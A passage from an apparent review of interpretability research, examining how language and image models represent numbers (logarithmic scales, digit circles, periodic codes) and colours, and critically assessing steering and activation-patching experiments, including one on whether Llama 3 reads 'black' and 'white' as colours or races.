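| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues describe Mistral as nearly logarithmic and the models with higher β as closer to linear. But none of these models is close to an evenly spaced line, since even 1.33 is far closer to 1 than to 10. The β for Llama 3.1 means little, because its numbers are not in order along the main direction.

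The design confounds a number's size with its length. Each group's numbers are on average one digit longer than the previous group's, so a direction that tracked only digit count would also give a β of 1. This is a concern for Pythia and Mistral, where length alone gave the letter strings an order score of 0.89. In Pythia, even the β values for letters and numbers are almost the same. Length is a less likely explanation for GPT-2, where the letter strings were barely in order. In every model, the main direction also explained 1.5 to 2.5 times as much of the variance among numbers as among letters.

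The result also depends on which direction in the activations is measured. Along the direction that best tracked the numbers' values, instead of the one with the most variation, β ranged from 1.15 in GPT-2 to 14.87 in Mistral, though the Mistral figure is very uncertain. Mistral's activations evidently contain one direction with nearly logarithmic spacing and another with much closer to even spacing. PCA finds the first because it accounts for more of the variation.

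### A circle for each digit

If a model stored numbers only as approximate magnitudes, its wrong answers should be close to the right ones. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers differed from the correct sum by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often one other than the last.

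In another test, the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If the model represented numbers on a line or a logarithmic scale, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest, but they were the hardest.

To look for the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained a linear probe for each digit of a number to map the activation to that digit's point on the circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got all of a number's digits right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B.

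They repeated the test with the same numbers written in other bases. Bases 9 and 11 are the fairest comparison with base 10, because they also need up to four digits for these numbers, and the probes succeeded only 7% to 12% of the time. Binary needs up to eleven digits, which all have to be right at once, so its low score (16% in Llama and 13% in Mistral) is less informative.

Probes that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions almost never succeeded. Levy and Geva conclude that the value is not represented accurately enough for arithmetic. This doesn't rule out a less exact representation of value, because the test was far stricter than the one for digits. A digit probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still give the right digit, but a probe with 2,000 positions can be off by only 0.09 degrees.

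Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They prompted the model with a number from 0 to 999 followed by "+ 0 =", so it only had to repeat the number. At layer 3, they moved the activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5. For example, flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce 325.

| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
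|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes answers in which the flipped digit was off by one. Levy and Geva compare the exact results with 0.1%, the chance of getting the intended number if the model's input were replaced by a random one. The effect looks large compared with this baseline and with the less than 1% achieved by pushing along a magnitude direction.

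A more demanding baseline is an intervention that randomises the chosen digit and leaves the others alone, which would produce the intended number 10% of the time and a close one about 30% of the time. The actual interventions produced the intended number barely more often than this, but exceeded the baseline for close numbers by a wider margin. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these directions affect a particular digit, but weaker evidence that the angle on the circle determines which digit the model outputs. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the models could also represent numbers in other ways.

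### Periodic codes

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied input embeddings, the fixed token vectors at layer 0. They chose models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They compared four probes. The linear and logarithmic ones calculate the number directly:

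linear: x = a·h + b

logarithmic: x = exp(a·h + b) − 1

The sinusoidal and binary probes instead give a score to each candidate number n from 0 to 999 and choose the highest:

score(n) = (W₁ sₙ)·(W₂ h)

The fixed list sₙ contains sine and cosine values for n in the sinusoidal probe and n's binary digits in the binary probe. Training adjusts only the tables of weights W₁ and W₂. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the researchers always tested the probes on numbers not used to train them.

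The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for most of the models and consistently better than the other probes. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so it can't succeed without a regular pattern in the embeddings.

The sinusoidal probe's advantage over the linear and logarithmic probes comes partly from how the probes are designed. The linear and logarithmic probes reduce the embedding to a single value, which must be accurate to within about 0.06% to round correctly for a number near 900. The sinusoidal probe compares the embedding with candidate numbers in 100 dimensions. The binary probe has the same form, so it is the better comparison. But the sinusoidal probe can combine its waves into complicated patterns, so its success does not by itself show that the embeddings consist of a few clean circles.

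Kadlčík and colleagues found one clear exception, OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings had little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic evidently does not require a periodic code in the input embeddings, though such a model could still build one in later layers.

The same group continued the work in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), with a stricter probe. Each of its features has to be a single wave, with an amplitude A, a phase φ and a frequency f that the probe learns:

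sₖ(n) = Aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖ n)

This probe was trained at every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary text such as recipes, legal documents and medical codes. In most cases it was more than 90% accurate on new numbers, with the lowest accuracy at the first and last layers. In most models, the information was concentrated in a few waves in the middle layers but spread over many in the outer layers.

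In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. Most of the other studies used short artificial prompts, so their findings may not hold for ordinary text.

Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models by breaking the pattern of each model's embeddings across the numbers 0 to 999 into waves of different frequencies. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the perfect match is partly a result of that choice. The agreement was still much higher than for random tokens that the models shared. Some of the shared frequencies may be slow waves, which any smooth trend across the numbers would produce, including a logarithmic curve.

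It is hard to tell with probes whether a model represents digits separately or uses a periodic code. On a circle with period 100, the numbers from 30 to 39 are all within 16.2 degrees of their midpoint. A digit probe still gives the right answer when the angle is off by up to 18 degrees, so it could read every tens digit correctly from this circle, even if the model had no separate representation of that digit.

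Levy and Geva's results for base 5 suggest that each decimal digit has more than one circle. Their probes got every base-5 digit right 67% of the time in Llama and 72% in Mistral, far more often than in any base except 10. The last digit in base 5 repeats every five numbers. A linear probe cannot extract this from a circle with period 10, because every linear readout of a circle rises and falls only once per turn. The activations must therefore have additional structure, such as a circle with period 5 alongside the one with period 10.

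### Comparing distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli argues that the disagreement comes from researchers' methods and that the tools of psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical quantities, can resolve it. His numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the multiples of ten from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. He put each number into five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and averaged the activations. He then measured the distance d between every pair of numbers m and n and fitted three formulas:

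line: d = a + b|m − n|

logarithm: d = a + b|log m − log n|

power: d = a + b|m^β − n^β|

In the power formula, β is 1 when numbers are evenly spaced along a line and approaches 0 when their spacing is logarithmic. Cacioli also used 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 physical distances, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

Cacioli had specified the hypotheses and the main layers in advance. The main layers were the later half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 16 in each. The logarithm fitted better than the line in all of them, for numbers, durations and physical distances, and with two measures of distance between activations. In Llama's best layers, it accounted for 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances between numbers, compared with 14% to 32% for the line. The fitted β was about 0.01. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, the logarithm also fitted better in every main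 layer, but it accounted for at most 54% of the variance except in the last layer, where the figure was higher. Llama had the same geometry before instruction tuning, so the geometry comes from the original training on text.

Cacioli also checked whether the number of digits could explain the result, a possible confound that is the main weakness of the study by AlQuabeh and colleagues. The logarithm of the value accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%, so the number of digits alone does not explain the logarithmic pattern.

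For durations and physical distances, the geometry depended on the unit. Equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than different quantities in the same unit. The models therefore do not place all durations on one scale. Some of the logarithmic pattern for durations may come from the order of the units, since seconds, minutes, hours and days name increasingly large amounts.

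Cacioli's study makes a strong case against an evenly spaced line, but the dispute it claims to resolve is partly a misunderstanding. The probes of Zhu and colleagues predicted the logarithm in every experiment, but Cacioli writes that they worked best with linear rather than logarithmic targets. Both studies' results fit a logarithmic scale, and both claim only that a linear formula can read it.

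The study is a much weaker test of the digit account and of periodic codes. Counting digits measures only a number's length, whereas Levy and Geva's account is about which digits the number contains. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the three formulas explained less than 20% of the variance. They explained more, so he never ran the analysis. The logarithm fits well, but the variance it leaves unexplained could still have a pattern.

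Judging from the list, the choice of numbers would also have hidden such patterns. Of the 16 numbers above 10, 15 are multiples of 10. All multiples of 10 are at the same point on a circle with a period of 2, 5 or 10, so these circles add nothing to the distances between those numbers. A period of 10 would show most clearly if numbers such as 7, 17 and 27 were unusually close together, but only one of the 325 pairs, 5 and 15, shares a last digit other than zero.

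### Coarse and fine structure in the same activation

A representation can contain both a logarithmic scale and circles, and different methods will then detect different parts of it. Suppose an activation contains the natural logarithm of the number along one direction, and a circle with period 10 and radius 0.3 in two other dimensions. The logarithms of 1 and 1,000 differ by 6.9, while no two points on the circle are more than 0.6 apart. The overall distances between activations therefore follow the logarithm closely, and comparing them would suggest a logarithmic scale. Over the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the circle would contribute only about 8% of the variance.

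The circle matters much more for neighbouring numbers. On the logarithmic direction, 347 and 348 are 0.003 apart, but on the circle they are 0.19 apart. If noise shifts each coordinate by about 0.02, the logarithm is only accurate to about 2%, so 347 could be any number from roughly 340 to 354. The same noise turns the angle on the circle by only about 4 degrees, so the last digit is still clear. Only 347 in that range ends in 7, so a probe that reads both parts can identify the number exactly.

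The choice of numbers adds to the differences between the methods. AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli used numbers spread over several powers of ten, which differ greatly in size. Kadlčík and colleagues used every number from 0 to 999 and counted a prediction as correct only if it was exact. Most of those numbers have three digits and differ little in logarithm from their neighbours, so a probe can do well only by using the fine structure.

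To better test whether the accounts are compatible, one could take every number in a range such as 300 to 399, remove the logarithmic trend from the distances, and look for repeating patterns in what remains. Štefánik and colleagues cite work on addition that already describes a combined representation, in which a line and circles form a helix.

The format of the question may determine which part of a number's representation affects the model's answer. In Cacioli's study, Llama was right 99.9% of the time when it compared two numerals. When the quantities were in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 89.2% as the ratio between them increased from 1.05 to 3. The model may compare digits when it can and otherwise rely on approximate size. However, Cacioli also found that pushing activations along a magnitude direction had little effect in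 the layers with the clearest logarithmic geometry.

### Numbers as strings of digits

A numeral can also be a label, as in a telephone number or a product code, where its size has no meaning. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested whether models mix the two uses. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and tried to predict the ratings from two measures of the distance between the numbers.

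One is a logarithmic distance:

d = 1 − exp(−|log m − log n|)

The logarithmic distance between two numbers is 1 minus the smaller divided by the larger, apart from a tiny correction for zero. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. By logarithmic distance, 10 is closer to 9 than 19 is (0.10 versus 0.53), but by edit distance 19 is closer (1 versus 2).

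On average, the logarithmic distance alone accounted for 61% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the edit distance raised this to 73%. With evenly spaced values instead of logarithmic ones, the combination reached only 57%. The mixture also depended on context:

| Numbers in the prompt | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 21% | 73% |
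| Marked as integers, int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| Marked as strings, str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

These ratings are outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about activations. The question "How similar are these numbers?" is also ambiguous, since a person might reasonably say that 199 and 999 look alike. But edit distance still affected the ratings when the prompt marked the numbers as integers.

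Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one to predict logarithmic distance and one to predict edit distance, from the activation at the end of the question. The logarithmic probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance. Some overlap is inevitable, because numbers with the same first digit tend to be close in value. Even so, the activations contain information about both distances, and the probes could not fully separate them.

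In a more practical test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target. In one example, the target was 785 parts per million and the options were 791, which is closer in value, and 685, which shares more digits with 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 36.9% of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, Llama's error rate rose to 47%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model may be unable to compare numbers that long, and shared digits aren't necessarily the cause of its errors.

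If a model split 785 and 685 into digits, the two numbers would share tokens, which could itself produce string similarity. Marjieh and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only numbers below 1,000, which they say are single tokens in all six models. This may not be true of Mixtral, because Mistral 7B, from the same company, splits numbers into digits. It is true of Llama 3, where the tokens for 785 and 685 are as separate as those for two unrelated words. Any similarity between their embeddings must therefore come from training, in which the model could learn about digits from how people use numbers in text.

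The digit probes also support this, since they were about equally accurate in Llama and Mistral although the two models split numbers into tokens differently. Tokenisation does affect where the information is and how early it appears. Mistral's last token for 347 is "7", so attention has to copy information about the 3 and the 4 to it. Levy and Geva's probes did poorly in the first few layers. Llama has to do the same copying for numbers that span several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues could read the second-to-last token of such a number from the activation at its last token 99% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, or about nine digits.

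## Interventions on colour

To test whether networks use the colour information that probes and distance comparisons reveal, researchers change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes.

### Replacing one colour with another

The substitution that Savietto and colleagues use to steer vision-language models can be written as a single formula, in which h is the activation and a and b are directions of length 1 for colours A and B:

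h' = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b

Here h·a is how far the activation extends along A. For example, if h = (3, 1), a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then h·a is 3. Removing 3a leaves (0, 1), and adding 3b, which is (1.8, 2.4), gives (1.8, 3.4).

Before the edit, the activation extended 3 along A and 2.6 along B. Afterwards it extends 1.8 along A and 3.8 along B. B is now the stronger of the two, but some of A remains because the directions overlap and every unit of b contains 0.6 units of a. With an overlap of 0.9, as two similar colours might have, 90% of A would remain.

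Many steering methods add a fixed vector at a strength the researcher chooses, but here the activation determines the strength. Savietto and colleagues apply the formula to all 256 image tokens, and a token whose activation has only a small component along the direction for red hardly changes. They therefore don't have to locate the red object first, but they also can't recolour one red object without changing another.

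### From synthetic shapes to photographs

To find a direction for each of six colours, Savietto and colleagues averaged the activations for images of a single shape of that colour on a white background. They subtracted the average over all the images and scaled the result to length 1. As an alternative, they trained a probe to detect each colour in crowded images and used the probe's direction.

They tested both kinds of direction on 60 photographs, ten per colour, each showing one main object. They first asked the model for the object's colour in one word and kept only the photographs it got right. They then repeated the question while replacing the true colour with each of the other five, making 300 interventions. An answer counted only if it was the exact name of the new colour, so "lime" did not count as green.

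| Source of the directions | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probes, limited to a few main directions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

If an edit only destroyed the information about colour and the model guessed among the six names, it would give the intended answer about 17% of the time. Edits using the averaged directions did far better, so the models' answers depend on those directions. The edits changed the output of the vision component, so they show that the language model gets colour from the vectors it receives there, but not what its later layers do with that information.

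The averaged colour directions also worked well on photographs, which contain shadows, highlights and many shades of the same colour, even though each direction came from a single shade on flat shapes. Directions for shape worked less well. When Savietto and colleagues repeated the test with them, the reported shape in photographs changed only 19.7% of the time in Qwen, 1.1% in InternVL and 25.8% in Gemma. Success depended heavily on the original shape. In Qwen, the rate was 86% for stars but 1% for squares, the most common shape in the collection. The evidence that colour directions work on photographs is still limited to six easily named colours and objects that are mostly one colour.

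A stricter test used combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square", in synthetic images with several objects. The researchers used the averaged directions to replace combination A with combination B, then asked the model separately whether A, B and a third object, C, were in the image. The edit succeeded if the model answered yes for B and C and no for A. This happened in 78.1% of cases in Qwen, 35.9% in InternVL and 75.3% in Gemma. Random yes-or-no answers would succeed 12.5% of the time, and an edit with no effect would always fail because the model would still answer yes for A.

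In InternVL, however, probe directions limited to a few main dimensions succeeded more often than averaging did (46.8%). The test changed colour and shape together, so InternVL's lower scores could come from either.

### Accurate probes that barely steer

The colour probes were at least 99.6% accurate on new synthetic images in all three models, but in Qwen and Gemma, intervening along the probes' directions rarely changed the colour the model reported.

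Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Red adds 1 to the first, and each unit of brightness adds 10 to the first and 1 to the second. A red patch with brightness n is then at (1 + 10n, n), and a patch of any other colour is at (10n, n). A probe can identify red perfectly by subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels out the brightness and leaves 1 for red and 0 for any other colour. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is about (0.1, −0.995), almost entirely along the second coordinate, which colour does not affect. Subtracting the average activation of other patches from that of red patches of equal brightness gives (1, 0), the direction in which colour moves the activation.

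If later layers read colour mainly from the first coordinate, pushing along the probe's direction will have little effect. The substitution formula makes this worse because a red patch's representation has a component of only 0.1 along that direction. Removing that component lowers the first coordinate by just 0.01.

Savietto and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, meaning directions that separate the training images but do not match how the model represents colour. The example suggests that some of the edits may also have been too small. Testing the probe directions at several fixed strengths would help distinguish these explanations. The probes were also trained on crowded scenes, while the averages came from images of single shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

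Still, another of their experiments shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering with it will work. For combinations of colour and shape, they trained simpler probes that gave equal weight to every image token. In Qwen, these were less accurate than the original probes (88.3% against 99.9%), but steering with them succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 0% for the originals. The improvement was smaller in Gemma, where steering with the simpler probes succeeded 10.4% of the time, and negligible in InternVL.

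### Ink colours and printed words in CLIP

Averaging worked much less well in CLIP, the model that matches images with sentences. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, used images of colour words printed in coloured ink. They averaged parts of CLIP's image vectors over all images with the same ink colour, and separately over all images with the same word. To edit an image's vector, they subtracted one average and added another. They counted an edit as successful if the new vector was more similar to a sentence about the new colour than to one about the old colour.

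Changing the word succeeded for every pair of colours, but changing the ink succeeded for only 36.67% of them. Teker and colleagues explain the difference by the geometry of the average vectors. Those for words had a mean length of 6.36, while those for ink colours had a mean length of 2.99 and pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.79. Two such ink vectors are only about 1.9 apart, so replacing one ink colour with another moves the image's vector very little.

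CLIP's image vector does contain the ink colour, though. When the researchers replaced the colour words with scrambled letters, CLIP matched about 78% of the images to the correct ink. Changing the ink as well as the word also raised the average advantage of the new colour's sentence over the old one's from 0.093 to 0.117, so the ink edit seems to shift CLIP's match towards the new colour.

The printed word may cause the ink edit to fail. If the image shows the word "red" in red ink and the edit changes only the ink, the word still makes the image similar to sentences about red. Repeating the ink edits on the scrambled words would test this. Teker and colleagues warn that their averages may miss part of a more distributed representation of ink colour, in which case 36.67% would underestimate how well ink colour can be steered.

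### Colour in the latent space of FLUX

FLUX.1 [Dev], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, generates a compressed code for an image, which a decoder with 50 million parameters turns into pixels. The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learned to compress and rebuild images. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. Each code has one vector for each patch of the image. FLUX starts with random vectors and adjusts them, here over 50 steps, until they form the code of a finished image.

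Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, encoded 400 plain images whose colours were spread evenly over HSV space. They averaged each image's patches and ran PCA on the averages. Three directions accounted for essentially all the variance. The first runs from light to dark. In the plane of the other two, the hues form a circle, and saturation is the distance from its centre. This arrangement resembles HSL (hue, saturation, lightness), a relative of HSV in which the colours fill a double cone with black at one tip and white at the other.

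Pach and colleagues turned this description into a set of formulas that need no training. They located eight reference colours in the three-dimensional space: black, white and six hues. To read the colour of a point, they measure how far along the line from black to white it lies, which gives a lightness l between 0 and 1. The point's angle around that line gives its hue, by interpolation between the two nearest reference hues. Its saturation is

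s = r / (R(1 − |2l − 1|))

where r is the distance from the line and R is the radius of the double cone at its widest. At a lightness of 0.75, the cone is half as wide as at its widest, so a point at a distance of 0.25R has a saturation of 0.5. Running the formulas in reverse gives the point for any desired colour.

The formulas apply to finished codes. During generation, the patches start near mid-grey and move away from it, and at step 10 the colours are only about an eighth as far apart as at the end. Pach and colleagues therefore measured the average position and spread of the colours at every step, using 26 generated images of coloured walls, and used these measurements to rescale each unfinished code to match the final step.

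To test the predictions, they compared them with the finished images using CIEDE2000, a revised version of the CIE's colour difference formula. For the average colour of an image, the results were:

| Images and method | Step 10 | Step 30 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls, formulas | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Walls, VAE decoder | 23 | 11 | 0 |
| Objects, formulas | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Objects, VAE decoder | 13 | 6 | 0 |

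The remaining error at step 50 comes from the formulas themselves, since the code is finished by then. Early in generation, the formulas predict the colour of walls much better than the decoder does, but the rescaling came from these same 26 images, which gives the formulas an advantage. On images of objects, they only match the decoder at step 10, and for individual pixels the decoder is better (an error of 21 against 31).

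### Changing colours during generation

To change a colour, Pach and colleagues shift the patches so that their average matches the target. Moving every patch by the same amount late in generation can destroy texture, while adjusting hue, saturation and lightness separately early in generation may have little effect. They combine the two methods and apply them at step 9. They can edit the whole image or only one object, which they locate using the generator's attention.

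They measured how often a benchmark called GenEval recognised the requested colour, and how close the result was to an exact target in 4,080 images of 20 objects in 51 colours:

| Method | Requested colour recognised | CIEDE2000 difference | Hue error | Saturation error | Lightness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour requested | 9% | 42 | 86° | 59% | 21% |
| Colour named in the prompt | 79% | 23 | 30° | 43% | 14% |
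| Edited code, object only | 68% | 14 | 14° | 37% | 6% |
| Edited code, whole image | 72% | 16 | 18° | 33% | 9% |

Choosing hues at random would give an average error of 90 degrees, so an error of 14 degrees is good evidence that the edits control hue. Editing the code works better than naming the colour in the prompt when the goal is an exact shade, but worse when the goal is a recognisable colour. Editing is better at exact shades partly because it uses the target's coordinates, whereas the prompt contains only a name such as "dark spring green". This extra information doesn't explain the whole advantage, because editing still did better in a smaller comparison where the researchers generated 50 images from each prompt and kept the one closest to the target. The average difference from the target was 19 for those images and 10 for editing the object's code.

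Saturation is much harder to control. For light and dark targets, the average saturation error of the object-only edit was over 50 percentage points, although HSL exaggerates the errors for very light and very dark colours. For example, a pink with RGB values of 255, 127 and 127 has an HSL saturation of 100%, while a barely duller pink, at 240, 140 and 140, has 77%.

The combined method works best at steps 8 to 10, but edits this early can alter fine details. Pach and colleagues preserved more detail by editing at steps 20 to 25, but this required a more accurate outline of the object. Objects with several colours shift towards the target colour but remain multicoloured.

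The same three-dimensional arrangement of colours appears in the latent spaces of three other generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Pach and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the arrangement is common. This evidence does not show whether the same formulas can predict and change colours in those generators.

### Image codes and colour concepts

An encoder could produce much the same double cone simply by applying a linear formula to the intensities of red, green and blue, the only three numbers in which plain images differ. When a cube of these intensities stands on its black corner, lightness increases towards the white corner and the hues run around the sides. The VAE has to preserve colour in some form because it is trained to rebuild the image. Fitting a linear formula to the 400 plain images would show how much of the structure the formula leaves unexplained.

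A JPEG file also typically stores brightness separately from colour, but that doesn't mean it contains a concept of colour. Editing a finished FLUX code doesn't show that the model has such a concept either, because the decoder is meant to turn a change in the code into a change in the pixels. The colour directions in vision-language models are closer to a concept, because each covers many shades of a colour and determines which word the model uses for it.

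Editing the code at step 9 is more informative, because FLUX then processes the altered code in the remaining steps. Pach and colleagues found that FLUX sometimes changed other content to suit the new colour. Reddening a steak made it look raw, and turning a tree stump green made it look covered in moss. When they recoloured a crystal ball, its reflection on the table changed too. The generator evidently combines the colour in the code with information about the object, but the latent space does not show how.

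The code carries information about colour and the generator uses it, so it meets two of the three philosophical criteria for a representation. The third, that a representation must be able to be wrong, is harder to apply. A vision-language model's answer about the colour of a photograph can be checked against the photograph, but this code determines the colour of a new image, so there is no existing colour to check it against.

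### Colour features from sparse autoencoders

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for colours and other visual properties in the layers of image generators instead of in their image code. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on activations from two generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, then steered each image with a single feature.

Finding the right feature is difficult because there are thousands and they are unlabelled. For each feature, Xu and colleagues collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, taking at most one per image. They averaged the patches' vectors from SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text as CLIP does. To make a dress red, they subtracted the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and chose the feature whose average was most similar to the difference. Without the subtraction, they might have chosen a feature for dresses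 instead of one for red. They then added the feature's direction to the activations in the region of the dress at every step of generation.

They tested this on 1,000 cases covering colour, material, texture and other properties. As a reference, they generated a second image from a prompt that named the desired property, then steered with the difference between the two sets of activations. In three settings, the best single features achieved 78% to 86% of the reference's improvement. These figures are on the high side, because SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the results, and the researchers chose the strength with the highest score for each case. The figures also combine all the properties, so they don't show how well colour alone can be steered.

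In one example with a red dress, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match. Xu and colleagues distinguish what activates a feature from what its direction does when added to the activations. A feature that responds reliably to red may therefore be a poor way to make something red, as may an accurate probe.

In vision-language models, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports much smaller effects from a different kind of steering, meant to correct answers about colour when an image conflicts with what language would lead one to expect. The steering direction was the average activation for conflicting images minus the average for ordinary ones, so it represented the conflict rather than a particular colour. On 293 test images, steering an early layer this way improved accuracy by 3.4%, and using features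 from a sparse autoencoder improved it by 3.8%. If these are shares of all the images, they amount to ten and eleven more correct answers, and a difference of one is no evidence that the sparse autoencoder helped. The models already answered 83.6% to 88.4% of colour questions correctly, which left limited room for improvement.

### "Black" and "white" as colours or races

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used activation patching to test whether Llama 3 8B represents the words "black" and "white" as colours or as races. The study compared the base model, trained only to predict text, with the aligned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

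The researchers gave each model ambiguous prompts that asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". They then copied the activations at "black" and "white" into a second prompt, in place of those at a blank word. The second prompt asked whether that word referred to race or colour. The score was the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers, so a positive score meant that the activations favoured colour.

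| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white" in prompts that specify colour | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behaved almost exactly like colour words. Their scores also varied similarly across layers, with a correlation of 0.944. In prompts about how far the model agreed with a stereotype, however, the score for "black" and "white" was only 0.005, so the representation depends on context as well as the words.

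Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment makes the model less likely to represent race in ambiguous prompts, whereas the base model represents both meanings. The scores support the claim about the aligned model better than the one about the base model. In the base model, even names that clearly indicate race scored only −0.038, barely different from words that clearly indicate colour. The question may not work well on a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions. If so, a score near zero doesn't show that the base model represents both meanings.

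Sun and colleagues returned to the word-pairing prompts to test whether these representations affect the model's answers. The aligned model linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons 97.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from an unbiased model. When the researchers replaced the activations at "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", the rate fell to 71.2% overall, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons. Edits in layers 5 to 14 had the largest effect, while those after layer 18 had little or none. Sun and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses the stereotype only when the model represents the words as races.

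This is good evidence that the activations at these two words influence the answer, but weaker evidence that race is the reason, because an edit that merely disrupted the model could also push its answers towards 50%. Repeating the replacement with activations from "Color: black and white" would be a useful control, since it should leave the bias high if that explanation is right.

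## Interventions on number and object count

Number allows a stricter test than colour because its values have an order. If researchers push an activation further along a magnitude direction, the model's answer should keep rising. If they copy the activity for five objects into a run with three objects, the answer should become five, not just something other than three.

### Copying a count from one image to another

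Activation patching works best with two inputs that differ in only one respect. Suppose one image shows three black dots, and another shows the same three dots in the same places plus two more. A vision-language model outputs "3" for the first and "5" for the second. The researcher saves the activations from the five-dot run, then runs the model again on the three-dot image, replacing the activations of some tokens at one layer with the saved ones. The later layers run as usual. Repeating this at every layer, with different groups of tokens, shows where a replacement changes the answer.

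If the answer changes from 3 to 5, the copied activations contain something that differs between the two images, and the later layers use it. But the copied information isn't necessarily a count, because two extra dots also add black area and outline. Copying all the image tokens at an early layer is not very informative, because it is much like giving the model the other image.

An unchanged answer also has several possible explanations. The edited tokens may not contain the count, or the model may have copied it to other tokens before the edit. Later layers may also restore the original count from the unedited tokens.

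### Changing the year or quantity a model states

An early result of this kind concerned numbers that a model recalls as facts. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and saved the activation at the end of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers. For each numeric property, such as birth year, they used 1,000 people or places. They then applied partial least squares regression to find directions along which the activations and the model's own answers vary together. Seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years that the 13-billion-parameter model gave.

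Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the activations along one direction at a time, at 80 strengths. Without a push, the model correctly answered that Popper was born in 1902. Along the fifth direction, its answers ran from 1880 at the most negative strength to 2012 at the most positive. The answers changed less smoothly along the first direction, where increasingly strong negative pushes produced 1887, then 1619, then 1815. For the population of Zittau, a German town, the answers ran from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, with a jump from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step up. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that such jumps may reflect numbers common in the training text, since 7.5 billion was once the world's population.

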